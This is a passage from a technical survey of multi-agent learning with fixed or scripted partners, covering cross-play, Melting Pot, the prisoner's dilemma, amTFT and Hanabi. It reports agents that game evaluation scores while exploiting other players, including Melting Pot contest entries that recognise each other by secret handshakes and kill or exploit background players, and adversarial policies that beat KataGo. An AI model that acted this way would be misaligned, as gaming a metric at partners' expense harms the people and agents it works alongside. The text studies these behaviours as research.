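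The test also makes little sense when the players have different roles. A receiver that has learned to read lantern signals has not learned to send them, so a copy of it would be a poor partner even though the code is a good convention.

The third kind of partner follows a rival convention. A learner that depends on its own convention should do badly with this partner, as A and B do with robots that keep left. If a learner does well, the task may need no convention, as in the apple-gathering game, or the learner may be adapting to each partner during play. C also does well, but because robots brake for it whichever side they keep to. Researchers can check for adaptation by looking at the first few encounters, before the learner has had time to observe its partner.

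A related experiment is to retrain the learner from scratch with a partner that keeps left. If the learner picked up its convention from its partner, it should now keep left. C would probably drive down the middle again.

### What the partner earns

To detect exploitation, researchers need to measure the partner's return as well as the learner's. A natural baseline is the partner's return when paired with a copy of itself. The training partner delivers 10 parcels with its copy but only 4 with C. A low partner return isn't enough to show exploitation, because B's unseen partners deliver only 3 parcels, yet B does just as badly. C, however, delivers 10 parcels instead of the 7 it would deliver by waiting its turn. Replacing the partner with a recording, which couldn't brake, would show that this gain depends on the partner's reactions.

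A partner's score against a copy of itself is a misleading baseline if the partner does badly in that pairing. When two of Press and Dyson's extortionate scripts meet, both end up defecting for good and earn 1 a round. By that standard, a learner could deprive such a script of most of what it earns from a cooperative player and still appear generous. For these partners, a better baseline is what they earn from a learner that cooperates.

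The learner's own return also means more when set against what was achievable. Sriraman and colleagues call this ratio coordination efficiency. If π is the learner's policy, σ the partner's and J their shared return, then

η(π, σ) = J(π, σ) / max J(π̂, σ),

where the maximum is over every policy π̂ that the learner could have used. A learner that earns 6 with a partner that allows at most 6 has an efficiency of 1. With a partner that allows 10, the same return gives 0.6.

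Sriraman and colleagues designed the ratio for shared rewards. In a mixed-motive game, where J has to be the learner's own return, exploitation scores higher whenever it gives the learner a higher return. Against a script that always cooperates, constant defection has an efficiency of 5/5 = 1 and constant cooperation 3/5 = 0.6. Against tit for tat, in the long run, cooperation has an efficiency of 1 and constant defection 1/3. High efficiency is therefore a sign that the learner is close to a best response, but it can't show whether the partner benefits.

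### Melting Pot: testing agents among strangers

Melting Pot is the most extensive use of these tests, and its 2022 version includes the two grim partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, which separates the rules and layout of a game from the other players in it. Agents can train in the game without limit, but they first meet the "background" players, which are frozen networks, during the test, when no agent learns. The 2021 version has more than 80 such scenarios. In some, a few tested agents join a larger background population and may have to fit in with its conventions. In others, the tested agents are the majority and a few background players join them. A third kind fills every place with copies of one agent.

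Leibo and colleagues ran three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version that learned from its own reward and a prosocial version that learned from the group's average reward. Agents often scored well with the companions they had trained with and poorly with strangers. The prosocial agents scored worse overall than the selfish ones in the tests. In some games they had learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could take advantage of them.

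In one game, for example, apples stop growing back if the players strip a patch bare. In the raw scores that Leibo and colleagues report, the three prosocial versions earned between 51 and 66 in training but only 16 to 25 in one test scenario and 6 to 13 in another. They still earned 44 to 66 with copies of themselves, so the copy test alone would not have revealed the problem. The selfish versions earned about 16 in training and in both scenarios. Their scores did not fall among strangers because they were already so low, so a small gap between training and testing needs to be read together with the scores themselves.

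The main Melting Pot score includes only the tested agents' returns. Leibo and colleagues also measured the background players' returns, which were higher on average when they played with prosocial agents. Background players usually earned more with the agents that had lower main scores.

Contestants later took advantage of this gap in the scoring. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams had agents in the final round of a 2023 competition, which used 51 hidden scenarios in four games. Eight teams beat the best earlier result. But many high-scoring teams left the background players with low returns, and the problem was worst among entries that followed hand-written rules, including the winner. In one game, two submitted agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory.

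*Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains how the winning agents recognised each other. In the territory game, they began with a set sequence of turns and beam shots, and treated any neighbour that did not perform it as an outsider. In another game, players must clean a river for apples to grow, and some background players start cleaning once another player does. Submitted agents lined up to identify one another, got the background players to start cleaning, and then only ate apples. Agents like these can do well with their own copies and still exploit everyone else.

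The successor contest, held in 2024, used language-model agents in text-based situations such as haggling over prices and choosing a pub with friends. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in some kinds of situations, including those that required agents to follow a convention. Several contestants said their agents did much better in the development scenarios than in the hidden ones, which may point to overfitting. However, contestants did not train the model itself. They wrote code around Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the result may not carry over to those.

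### A program that beats a champion and loses to amateurs

The board game Go is an extreme case of a learner profiting from a fixed opponent. One player's win is the other's loss, so there is no cooperation to undermine, and exploitation here means, more loosely, profiting from a particular weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against frozen versions of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting by luring it into serious blunders.

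The attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to most amateurs. Wang and colleagues treat this circular ranking as a sign that the attacker was exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. A player that was simply better at Go would have beaten the amateurs too.

Testing the attacker against another strong program would not have exposed it so clearly, because its method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training. A useful test partner therefore has to lack the weakness the attacker exploits, and it may be a much weaker player overall.

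Later attempts to fix KataGo stopped the original attacker but not the kind of attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker no longer won any games, but after more training against the defended program it won 92%.
- Nine rounds of training the program and the attacker in turn produced a program that could handle nearly all the attacks it had seen. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games at one search setting, with less than 5% of the program's training compute.
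- A program built on a different type of neural network turned out to have the same weakness.

The original attacker had thus overfitted to one version of KataGo, but it also exploited a weakness that later versions retained. If a learner fails with a slightly changed partner, that doesn't prove the partner is safe, because a little more training may restore the exploit.

### Deciding who shares the convention

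Cross-play can reveal overfitting only if researchers know which partners the learner ought to work with, and they can't learn this from the scores alone. Sriraman and colleagues use a definition of a convention based only on returns. This definition is useful for sorting a large set of agents into groups, but it can make overfitting indistinguishable from a clash of conventions.

Learner B shows why. It earns 10 with its copy, the unseen right-keepers earn 10 among themselves, and B and an unseen right-keeper earn 3 each when paired. With the margin δ = 6 from the earlier driving example, a mixed pair follows different conventions if it earns 4 or less. B would then count as following another convention, although it keeps right like the rest. By the same argument, any overfitted learner whose copies do well together could be said to follow a different convention.

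One could argue that stopping on the tile is a small convention, since robots that share the habit work well together. That depends on whether the robots B is supposed to work with can be expected to stop there, which the returns don't show. Researchers have to decide this before they look at the results.

An experimenter can write partners that all obey a stated rule, such as keeping right, and differ in everything else. The 2023 contest did something similar in a farming game, and its appendix lists one population that conventionally plants red berries and another that plants green ones. An experimenter can also classify trained agents by their behaviour, such as how much time they spend on the right. In its tests with people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* measures both the score and how often players block each other's way per delivery. For mixed-motive games, Smith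 and colleagues sort the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative in advance.

If the partners stand in for people, experimenters also need to check their choice of partners against people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) trains agents with simulated partners that have human-like limits of perception and movement. These agents match the strongest alternatives in cross-play, but a planned study has yet to show whether the cross-play rankings hold with human players.

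## In repeated dilemmas, do learners reciprocate with scripted players or take advantage of them?

Learners trained with scripted players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually learn to cooperate with scripts that punish defection. Some also learn to identify scripts that don't punish it, and defect against those. How often this happens seems to depend on the mix of scripts and on what the training procedure rewards.

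### Eight fixed opponents

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used artificial evolution to breed players for a fixed set of opponents. The opponents came from his earlier computer tournament, in which 62 entries from six countries played one another and tit for tat came first. Eight entries could represent the rest, because a rule's scores with those eight explained 98% of the variance in tournament scores.

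Each evolved player chose its move based on the last three rounds. A round can end in four ways, so there are 4·4·4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters, each C or D, gave a move for each. Six more letters described three imaginary rounds before the game, which the player used to choose its opening moves. These 70 letters can encode 2⁷⁰ strategies, or about 10²¹, far too many to try one by one.

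Each run began with 20 players with random strings. Each player met each of the eight opponents in a game of 151 rounds, with the usual 3 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting alone. Its score was an average over the eight games, weighted to reflect the whole tournament. A player with an average score got one mating, a player one standard deviation above average got two, and a player one standard deviation below got none. Each pair of parents had two offspring, whose strings combined pieces of both parents' strings and occasionally had a letter changed at random. Axelrod carried out 40 runs of 50 generations each.

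Most runs produced rules much like tit for tat. They kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, defected when the other player defected without provocation, and cooperated again once the two players had reconciled. They also shared one of tit for tat's weaknesses, continuing to defect after three rounds of mutual defection. The evolved rules made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time. Most cooperated almost fully with seven of the eight opponents and did badly only with Adjuster, an entry that varies its rate of defection to try to exploit the other player.

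In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the median player did substantially better than tit for tat. Axelrod's threshold for this was 450 points, compared with tit for tat's 428. Unbroken cooperation with every opponent would have earned 3·151 = 453. These players always defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, then used the opponent's response to choose their next moves. They continued to exploit one of the eight opponents. With most of the others they could "apologize" and return to mutual cooperation, although they cooperated somewhat less with two opponents than the tit-for-tat-like rules did. None of the rules that people had entered in the tournament could do this.

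Trying to exploit opponents was worthwhile because defecting once against tit for tat and then returning to cooperation loses only one point, while the average gain was 22 points. If all eight opponents had counted equally, that gain would have meant 8·22 = 176 points in total, or more than one extra point in every round with the exploited opponent. The actual weights were unequal, so this is only a rough estimate.

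Axelrod argues that most runs missed this opportunity because they got stuck on a local peak. Once a population has learned to reciprocate, a mutant that defects in the first round loses points unless it already has the right replies to everything that can happen next, and it is unlikely to acquire all of them at once. The share of runs that ended in exploitation also depended partly on how the learners searched. Against the same opponents, 5 runs in 40 produced the more profitable rules when each offspring had only one parent, instead of 11.

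Axelrod did not conclude that these rules were better than tit for tat, because they were highly specialised for fixed proportions of eight particular opponents and he thought they would probably not do well elsewhere. He also pointed out that if unsuccessful rules became rarer over time, the exploiters would gradually eliminate the victim their success depended on. This could not happen in the experiment, since the same eight opponents returned in every generation however badly they had done.

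### Opponents that evolve or learn too

For comparison, Axelrod removed the eight scripted opponents and had the 20 players of each generation play one another. In a typical run, cooperation declined at first because few of the randomly generated players responded to what the other side did, and the best reply to an unresponsive player is to defect. The trend reversed after 10 or 20 generations, when some players had begun to reciprocate cooperation. They did very well with each other and lost little to the defectors. As they spread, average scores rose.

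Cooperation that evolves this way can be fragile. Darwen and Yao (1995), in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*, also evolved players against one another and found that cooperation almost always came to dominate. But some populations consisted of naive cooperators that a strategy could exploit by defecting first. When this happened, the average score dropped suddenly and recovered only when less naive cooperators emerged. The cooperators probably became naive because players that always meet cooperation gain nothing from being able to retaliate, so selection does not preserve that ability.

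Darwen and Yao reduced the problem by making every player face one strong, non-evolving strategy in addition to the rest of the population. The resulting players did better against both opponents from the training games and opponents they had never met, so the fixed partner made them more robust. Axelrod's fixed opponents had made some of his players more specialised, but his players had faced only those opponents.

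A fixed partner is also easier for reinforcement learners to deal with than another learner. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained some Q-learners against tit for tat and others against another Q-learner. The learners differed in how much of the past they could see, how long they explored, and whether they stored what they learned in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which can retain information from much earlier rounds.

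All the learners in Sandholm and Crites' study learned to play optimally against tit for tat, which means cooperating steadily if a learner gives enough weight to later rounds. Littman and Stone's learner, which had no memory, failed to do this. Sandholm and Crites' learners had a record of past play, which may explain the difference.

When the partner was also a Q-learner, all the learners had difficulty. Those with tables, longer histories and longer exploration did best. Sandholm and Crites say the difficulty arose because the partner kept changing and had no built-in policy that encouraged cooperation. Tit for tat removes both obstacles, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. A script that always defects would be just as stable, but no learner would cooperate with it for long.

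### Training against more than 170 scripts

Thirty years after Axelrod's experiment, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used a much larger collection of opponents. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they trained players against more than 170 strategies from an open-source library. They mostly used artificial evolution, typically running 500 generations of 40 players. Some players were lookup tables like Axelrod's, while others were small neural networks or finite state machines, which switch between a limited number of internal states during the game.

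Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per game. The top 11 strategies by median score were all ones they had trained to maximise their own total payoff. The winner, a lookup table that used the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, averaged 2.955 points a round. The best strategy designed by a person, which builds a model of its opponent during the game, averaged 2.857.

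The best players never defected first, yet they profited from weaker opponents that tried to defect. One of the trained players, which came tenth, is simple enough to show how this can work. It looks back one round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Probability that the trained player now cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 |
| Only the trained player cooperated | 0.52 |
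| Only the opponent cooperated | 0 |
| Both defected | 0.12 |

Suppose both players are cooperating when the opponent defects once, then goes back to cooperating for good. About half the time, the trained player ignores the defection and cooperation continues. Otherwise it defects in the next round, while the opponent cooperates. The third row then applies for as long as the opponent cooperates, so the trained player keeps defecting and earns 5 points a round while the opponent earns nothing. Tit for tat would have defected once and then gone back to cooperating. If the opponent never defects, the trained player stays in the first row and earns 3 points a round, although it could earn 5 by defecting.

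This player cooperates conditionally but exploits an opponent that lets it. A test that checked only whether it ever defects first would miss the exploitation.

The lookup table that won on total score beat about 48 of its 175 opponents in an average tournament, so its high score did not come mainly from outscoring them. None of the 15 strategies with the highest scores was among the 15 with the most wins. The strategies with the most wins included a script that always defects, which beat about 162 opponents, and one of the extortionate scripts from Press and Dyson's family, which beat about 151. Tit for tat never beat anyone, because it can only draw or fall slightly behind.

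Some caution is needed in treating the ranking as evidence of general skill, because the trained players had practised with many of the strategies that they met in the tournament. Harper and colleagues say in the preprint that they trained most of them with an older version of the library, so the model-building strategy and several others were new to those players. The order also changed when each move had a 5% chance of being flipped by mistake. The model-building strategy then came first, two players trained with such errors came second and third, and the lookup table that had won the error-free tournament dropped out of the top 15.

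### Why did only Axelrod's players defect first?

Both experiments rewarded a player's own score against a fixed set of opponents, but the best of Axelrod's players defected in the first round, while the best of Harper and colleagues' players never did. The variety of the opponents may explain this difference, though neither study tested that by varying the number of opponents.

Defecting in the first round is risky because the learner doesn't yet know how its opponent will respond. Over 200 rounds, compared with steady cooperation, constant defection gains 400 points against a script that always cooperates and loses 396 against grim, which never forgives a defection. One grim opponent therefore cancels almost all the gain from one that always cooperates. A set of eight scripts may happen to include one that the learner can exploit and few that punish defection severely. A large set is likely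 to include many unforgiving scripts, and a learner that provokes them all can't do well on average.

Harper and colleagues make a related suggestion. Their training did not produce extortionate players, and they think this may be partly because several of the training opponents retaliate harshly.

The cooperative opening may instead be an accident of the search, unrelated to the opponents. Most of Axelrod's populations also settled on cooperating first, although a better strategy was available, because the path to it led through worse ones. The later training may have stopped at a similar local optimum. Harper and colleagues propose forcing all strategies to defect in the first round to see how they fare, which would help to decide between the explanations. If players retrained under this rule scored higher than the current ones, that would support the search explanation.

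### Handshakes that exclude outsiders

The learners so far were rewarded for their own scores. When researchers instead rewarded players for taking over a population, some players learned to cooperate only with copies of themselves.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, used a model of evolution called the Moran process. All members of a small population play one another. The model then picks one member to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and removes another at random. This repeats until only one strategy is left. The researchers trained three players, TF1, TF2 and TF3, to maximise their chance of being the one left. Each training population began as half copies of the player in training and half copies of a fixed opponent strategy from a set of 150.

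TF1 opens with two cooperative moves and a defection. If the other player does the same, TF1 cooperates until the other player defects. Otherwise it defects. Apart from TF1 itself, only one strategy in the study established cooperation with it, after about 20 rounds. TF2 opens with one cooperative move and a defection. Against a copy of itself, it defects once more and then cooperates, but it treats nearly every other strategy in the study as an enemy.

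Knight and colleagues call such an opening a handshake and stress that nobody programmed it into the players. Two copies of TF1 lose only 2 points each, because they earn 1 instead of 3 in the third round, and two copies of TF2 lose only 4 each over the second and third rounds.

The handshake is arbitrary, as conventions are. TF1 and TF2 ended up with different sequences, either of which works as long as both players use it, and the two types do not cooperate with each other. The fixed partners from training are not part of this convention. It helps the learners coordinate with their copies and exclude everyone else. Entrants in the 2023 Melting Pot contest had used recognition signals in much the same way.

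A player trained for its own score would have little reason to do this. When TF1 meets a reciprocator that would have cooperated, the two end up in mutual defection, and each earns about 1 a round instead of 3. In the Moran process, however, the partner's loss also helps TF1, because a strategy spreads according to how its payoff compares with those of others.

Suppose one reciprocator joins 11 copies of TF1. Ignoring the opening rounds, it earns about 1 a round from each TF1, for a total of 11. Each TF1 earns 3 from each of the 10 other copies and 1 from the newcomer, for a total of 31, so the newcomer's strategy will probably die out. If one TF1 joins 11 reciprocators instead, it earns 11 and each reciprocator earns 31. This matches what Knight and colleagues found when they tested 164 strategies against each other in populations of up to 14. Strategies with handshakes were the best at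 resisting invaders, while the best invaders were players trained to maximise their own payoff.

Strategies trained to take over a population do not always develop a handshake, a series of opening moves that lets copies recognize each other. TF3, which has no handshake, cooperates with anyone who cooperates, tolerates a few defections and then defects for the rest of the game. Of the three strategies, only TF3 was trained with random errors, which affected 1% of moves. An error in the opening could keep two copies from recognizing each other, which might explain the lack of a handshake. But TF3 also trained in the smallest population and had half as many internal states as the other two, so the errors may not be the reason.

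Rewarding a learner for outdoing its opponents doesn't have to produce hostility to outsiders, either. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained Q-learners to increase both their own payoff and their advantage over the opponent. The opponents included fixed scripts, such as tit for tat and several of its more forgiving or more suspicious relatives. One learner arrived at a rule that mostly copies the other player's last move, with two exceptions:

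- If it cooperated in the first round and the other player defected, it cooperates again in the second.
- If both players have defected in the last two rounds, it offers cooperation.

Both exceptions make it easier to restore cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players that start with different moves take turns defecting forever, but two players using this rule soon cooperate.

A constant defector can take advantage of the rule. If the rule opens a 20-round game by cooperating, it cooperates with the defector in the first two rounds and then in every third round from the fifth to the last, eight times in all. The defector earns 8·5 + 12·1 = 52 points and the rule only 12. But a constant cooperator would earn 60 points against the rule, so a selfish partner still has a reason not to defect throughout.

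When Su and colleagues added the new rule to a group of seven known scripts, every script's average payoff rose. The new rule came a close second to a version of tit for tat that punishes repeated defections more and more severely. In a larger simulation where successful strategies spread by imitation, the new rule eventually took over the population without using a handshake, because it did well with the other cooperative strategies and even better with its own copies.

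### Reciprocity in a game with more than two moves

In the prisoner's dilemma, a scripted player can tell immediately whether the other player has cooperated. In richer games, cooperation takes a long series of ordinary actions, and the script has to work out which of them count as cooperative. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a fixed partner that does this, called approximate Markov tit for tat (amTFT).

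Their main test was a game called Coins, in which two players move around a 5 × 5 board where coins in the two players' colours appear from time to time. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The pair does best if each player takes only its own colour, but each player has an incentive to take every coin.

To build amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich first trained two policies by self-play. Agents that each received the sum of both players' rewards learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Agents that received only their own rewards learned to grab every coin. amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and keeps an account of how much its partner has gained by departing from it. Let Q(s, a) be the partner's expected return if it takes action a in situation s and both players cooperate from then on, and let a_C be the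 action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. The partner's gain from action a is then

d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C).

amTFT estimates d by simulating the game many times from each of the two actions. When the gains add up to more than a set threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for k steps and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1. To take invented numbers, if the partner has gained 1 point, α is 2 and each step of punishment costs the partner 0.1 points, the punishment must last more than 20 steps.

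Lerer and Peysakhovich tested several fixed policies by pairing each with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one. They also did this in a version of the video game Pong where scoring a point earns 1 and costs the other player 2. The difference between the two partners' returns shows whether cooperating pays:

| Fixed policy | Partner's gain from cooperating, Coins | Partner's gain from cooperating, Pong |
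|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | −41 | −14 |
| Always selfish | −58 | −19 |
| Grim | −59 | −18 |
| amTFT | 33 | 2.5 |

A partner earned more by cooperating only when playing with amTFT. The result for grim is surprising because grim rewards cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. But a fixed partner can encourage cooperation only if it recognises the learner's attempts to cooperate, and this version of grim treated harmless differences as defections. It switched permanently to its selfish policy as soon as its partner's action differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen, even though a player can often reach its own coin by several equally good routes. As a result, even two copies of grim earned only 2 points each in Coins, compared with 63 for two copies of amTFT.

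These tests involved no learning. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained selfish learners in Coins, the learners exploited the cooperative policy but cooperated with amTFT. Both players earned more when the fixed partner used amTFT than when it was selfish, so even someone who cared only about the fixed partner's score would have had a reason to choose amTFT.

This may have been easier to learn because amTFT resumes cooperating when the punishment ends, whatever its partner did in the meantime, whereas tit for tat waits until its partner cooperates. A learner that has started defecting therefore gets regular chances with amTFT to find out what cooperation is worth. But a partner that never stops defecting can exploit each return to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that amTFT could limit these losses by raising α after every punishment.

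In Pong, the cooperative policy also earned more with amTFT than the selfish policy did, so the learner would have gained by cooperating. But their training method was unstable there, so the learner could not reliably learn to cooperate.

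## When the reward is shared, do learners take up a fixed partner's conventions?

A shared reward rules out exploitation, but a learner may still overfit to its partner instead of picking up the partner's convention. The card game Hanabi is a good test of this because players rely on conventions to understand each other's hints.

### Hanabi with scripted partners

In Hanabi, two to five players together build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in ascending order. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in another player's hand. A hint uses up a token from a shared supply, and a discard restores one. The team scores a point for each card played correctly, up to 25, and loses a life for each mistake. If the team loses three lives, the game ends and, under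 strict scoring, the team gets zero.

The literal meaning of a hint such as "this card is red" often doesn't tell the receiver what to do. If both players assume that a hinted card is playable, the receiver can play the red card without knowing its number. Players can also agree on more elaborate codes, for instance that a yellow hint means the fifth card is playable, whatever its colour. Such codes convey more information but mislead anyone who doesn't know them. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) reports that one learning agent scored over 20 points when paired with itself but close to zero when paired with separately trained versions of itself.

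Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, trained learners with seven simple scripts, most of them inspired by human play. Each learner used Rainbow, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, and trained with one script for 27.5 million steps of two-player Hanabi. Two of the scripts play so badly that they score close to zero with almost any partner. The other five (IGGI, Internal, Outer, VDB and Piers) play cards that are certain to be safe, and they tend to give hints about playable cards. VDB and Piers also take risks, playing a card if its estimated chance of being playable is better than 60%.

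After training, each pair of agents played 1,000 games. The table gives average scores for the five competent scripts and the learners that trained with them. "The other four" are the competent scripts that the learner did not train with.

| Training partner | Learner with its training partner | Learner with the other four | Training partner with the other four | Learner with its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
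| IGGI | 11.0 | 4.3 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Internal | 9.3 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 3.9 |
| Outer | 8.4 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.4 |
| VDB | 15.9 | 10.1 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| Piers | 15.2 | 9.4 | 15.9 | 4.2 |

The learners trained with VDB and Piers came within two points of what those scripts score with copies of themselves, but no learner scored more than 4.2 with a copy of itself.

Any two of the five competent scripts score at least as much together as the weaker one does with its own copy. By the definition in *ConventionPlay*, the five therefore share a convention, even if the margin ε is zero. A learner that had fully adopted this convention should have done about as well with the other four scripts as its training partner did, but none of the learners came close.

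The learner trained with IGGI is the clearest case of overfitting. It scored 11.0 with IGGI but only 2.1 with Outer, although IGGI and Outer score 15.3 together. The learners trained with VDB and Piers overfitted less. With unfamiliar scripts, they scored about 60 to 65% of what their training partners did. The learner trained with Internal did slightly better with the other four scripts than with Internal itself, probably because those scripts are stronger players. It had learned something that worked with the whole group, but copies of it scored only 3.9 together.

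The learners may score very low with copies of themselves because they have learned roles that complement their training partners'. Canaan and colleagues point out that IGGI and Outer prefer to give hints about playable cards, so a learner can come to treat every hint as a signal to play. IGGI and Outer also never act on incomplete information, so a learner's hint about an unplayable card does no harm. The learner may therefore trust every hint it receives while giving its own carelessly. This works with a reliable and cautious partner, but two such learners will mislead each other and soon lose their three lives. Canaan and colleagues offer this as a possibility and had not yet examined the games to confirm it.

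But complementary roles can't explain why the learner trained with IGGI did so badly with Outer, because Outer is just as cautious as IGGI and also tends to hint at playable cards. The results fit a mixture of overfitting and complementary roles, with some learners also picking up part of the scripts' shared convention.

Training with a fixed partner was still more useful than training without one. Canaan and colleagues trained five Rainbow agents by self-play, which scored between 17.8 and 19.3 with one another but averaged only 5.2 to 6.5 with the five competent scripts. Another learner played each training game with a script chosen at random from the seven. It scored 16.3 with IGGI, compared with the specialist's 11.0, even though it had spent only about a seventh of its training with IGGI. With its own copy it scored only 5.6, though this was the best result of any learner trained with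 scripts.

Each script in these experiments had only one learner, so some of the differences between scripts may be due to chance. The learners' view of the game's history was also limited to the last action and what hints had revealed, so they couldn't work out which partner they had and adapt to it.

Work from 2025 and 2026 still treats playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners as an open problem. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides simulated human players for testing agents. These players were built from more than 100,000 games between people, using imitation and reinforcement learning. The paper also releases 3,079 human games and includes a player based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 among its baselines. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which draws on a study of 94 people who played Hanabi with one another and with two artificial agents,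 states that skill with a single training partner typically does not transfer to others. Good scores may also not be enough, since *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a team's final score only weakly predicted how much the human player liked the AI.

### Learning a convention from a few observations

A learner can't always practise with the group it will join. A self-driving car, for example, can't learn the rules of the road by crashing into real drivers for millions of episodes. In their work on existing social conventions, Lerer and Peysakhovich propose using a small sample of the group's behaviour instead. They call the method observationally augmented self-play. It works as follows:

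1. Record a few situations that members of the group have faced and what they did in each.
2. Train a full set of agents together in a simulator, so that the learner's partners are learning too.
3. At each update, change each agent's policy to increase both its return and the probability of the recorded actions.
4. Take one trained agent and put it into the real group, whose policies stay fixed.

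For agent i, the training procedure tries to maximise

J_i(π) + λ Σ log π_i(a | s),

where J_i(π) is the agent's expected return when all the agents follow their current policies π. The sum runs over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a for that agent's role. Each logarithm is zero if the policy is certain to choose the recorded action, and strongly negative if it almost never does. The weight λ sets how much the recordings count, and Lerer and Peysakhovich used a value of 1.

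The recordings make training more likely to end in the right convention. In a simplified form of self-play, one player starts with a random policy, and the players then take turns switching to a best response to each other until neither changes. The starting policies that lead to a given convention form its basin of attraction. Lerer and Peysakhovich replace the starting policy's actions with the recorded ones wherever they have a recording, then run the same process.

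Suppose a road has five stretches and a policy picks a side for each one. The best response to any policy is to drive the whole road on the side that the other car uses on most stretches. Of the 2⁵ = 32 possible starting policies, 16 lead to driving on the right. If the learner has seen the group keep right on one stretch, its starting policy needs to keep right on at least two of the other four, and 22 of the 32 policies do. With two observations, 28 policies lead to driving on the right, and with three, all 32 do. The learner therefore doesn't need to see the group's behaviour on every stretch, because the best response applies the majority side to the whole road.

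Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a general version of this for games in which a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner follows it, and in which repeated best responses always converge. In such games, recordings never shrink the basin of attraction of the group's convention, and some recordings enlarge it. The proof assumes that the recordings change only the starting point. Forcing an agent to match them throughout training could create new equilibria, as in the earlier example of five agents, one of which must always pick A. In the experiments, a constant weight λ did not seem to cause this problem.

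In the first of the method's three test games, ten agents drive around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs without recordings, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. With 20 recorded actions, two for each agent, the method reliably led to a compatible convention. Imitation alone needed more data than that to produce a good driver.

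The second game has a speaker and a listener. The speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and can send one of 20 symbols, and both earn more the closer the listener is to the goal. Even if each landmark gets only one symbol, there are 20·19·18 = 6,840 possible codes, and agents from separately trained pairs couldn't understand each other. A new speaker could learn the code by imitation alone, since it only has to match three landmarks with three symbols. A listener also has to learn how to move, and imitation failed badly with fewer than about 1,000 recorded actions. Combining self-play with far fewer recordings gave good results.

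In the third game, a stag hunt on an 8 × 8 grid, a player earns 1 point for each plant it gathers, and both players earn 5 if they reach a stag at the same moment. Early in training a partner rarely hunts, so hunting seldom succeeds. Agents trained without recordings never learned to hunt together, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards temporarily to create partners that did. Learners that trained with a moderate number of recordings from these partners often adopted their convention of hunting in the original game, and earned more than pairs that had trained together without recordings.

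All three games suit the method because nobody gains by abandoning the group's convention. The method also assumes that the group has settled on an equilibrium, which may not be true of people who make mistakes or are still learning.

Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, reduce the number of complete recordings needed by adding records of the group's actions without the situations that prompted them. A second network learns to distinguish the group's actions from the learner's, and the learner trains to make the two indistinguishable. This pushes the learner to use each action about as often as the group does, which rules out many policies. For example, with six equally likely situations and three actions, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible policies. If the group uses each action in two situations, only 6!/(2!·2!·2!) = 90 of these policies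 use the actions in the same proportions.

But frequencies alone can't always identify the convention. In the lantern example with three equally likely reports, all six workable codes use each signal equally often. A learner given only the frequencies could rule out the other 21 ways of assigning signals to reports, but it would need some complete recordings to choose among the six. Tucker and colleagues report improvements over the earlier method with as few as two recordings.

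### Cooking with a frozen imitation of people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that the group plays an equilibrium and trained learners with a fixed partner that imitated human players, including their mistakes. Their game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The game has five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way and others that require a sensible division of work.

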